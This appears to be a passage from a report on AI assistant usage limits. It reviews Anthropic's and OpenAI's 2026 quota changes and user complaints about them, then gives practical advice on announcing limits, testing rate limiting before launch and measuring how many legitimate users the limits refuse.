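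On 13 May, the company also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent for a limited time. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) shows an extension to 19 August. According to paddo's *The Raise That Is a Cut* (2026), the increase eventually ran for four months and had four end dates. On 29 August, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard limits by 25 percent from 14 September, and added that this was a 17 percent reduction from current levels. Both figures are correct, because if the standard limit is 100, subscribers had 150 over the summer and 125 afterwards. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted the notice, had to read it several times before he saw that it was bad news. paddo thinks users were wrong to treat 150 as the baseline, but four months is long enough for people to build their work around the higher limit.

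Within one summer, OpenAI dropped a five-hour cap for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and then restored it in late August for Codex, its programming tool, and for ChatGPT's Work mode. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collected users' reactions. One said the cap had stopped a project halfway through. Others complained about both companies' unscheduled resets, which give people a fresh allowance but waste whatever they had saved. "You can't plan your usage across the week," one wrote. In September, users also objected to multipliers that make some models use up the allowance faster, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026).

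These complaints come mostly from one discussion site, Hacker News, where heavy users are common, so they can't show how many subscribers were unhappy. But the users who complained agreed on the problem. They objected less often to the size of the limit than to the difficulty of knowing what it would be next week.

Anthropic's latest change makes limits depend on how much it trusts an account. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that most current subscribers to the $200 plan no longer have a five-hour cap, while newer accounts may keep it for now. Weekly allowances stayed the same. A short-term cap mostly evens out the load, so lifting it for established customers does little harm as long as the weekly cap stays in place.

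The assistant's owner can avoid most of this trouble with little effort. The owner should announce a change at least two weeks ahead, giving the old and new limits, the date and the share of users it will affect. A temporary increase needs one end date that the owner keeps to. Users should be able to see how much of their quota they have left. If the owner resets quotas early after a fault, it is kinder to add questions to what people have left than to restart their week.

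### Checks before launch

The owner should test the limits from outside, with ordinary accounts, before enforcing them:

1. Send 101 questions from one account in a day, slowly enough to stay under the limit per minute. The software should answer the 100th and refuse the 101st, with code 429, the reset time and a link for requesting more. Repeat the test just after the reset, and again for the weekly quota and the document cap.
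2. Use 99 of the 100 questions, then send 20 at the same moment. Exactly one should get an answer.
3. Log in to 30 test accounts from one address and ask a question from each within a minute. All 30 should get answers. Then try it with a class code, and through a mobile connection.
4. Apply for a higher quota as a stranger would, and time the reply. Ask somebody who uses a screen reader to read the refusal message and follow its link.

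The third test finds mistakes that are hard to see in the settings. Before their own launch, Wikimedia's engineers noticed that all the anonymous programs on the foundation's cloud service would have shared one counter, because their requests came from a single internal address. They decided to count by each program's description of itself instead, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

A final two-week dry run of the chosen limits measures the share of legitimate users they would refuse. Suppose 42 of the 5,000 accounts reach a limit and staff find two of them suspicious. The other 40 are 0.8 percent of users, which is within a target of 1 percent. The owner should also calculate the share for each kind of user, because limits that affect few users overall can still affect many in one group. If 25 of those 40 accounts belong to the 100 people who registered as researchers, the limits would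 refuse a quarter of all researchers. In the Wikimedia ticket, an engineer accepted that the share of new users affected could not be zero, because some of the people a limit stops are scrapers.

The first limits will probably be wrong, so the launch plan needs a review date, perhaps three months ahead, and the name of the person responsible. OpenAlex, for example, raised its daily allowance for people without a key from $0.01 to $0.10 within a few months of introducing it. At the review, that person should repeat the extraction calculation as well as the count of refusals, because other changes to the tool can undo a limit. If a colleague improved the assistant's answers by letting it draw on ten documents instead of three, an account limited to 50 questions a day could reach 70 percent of an easy collection in 12 days instead of 38.
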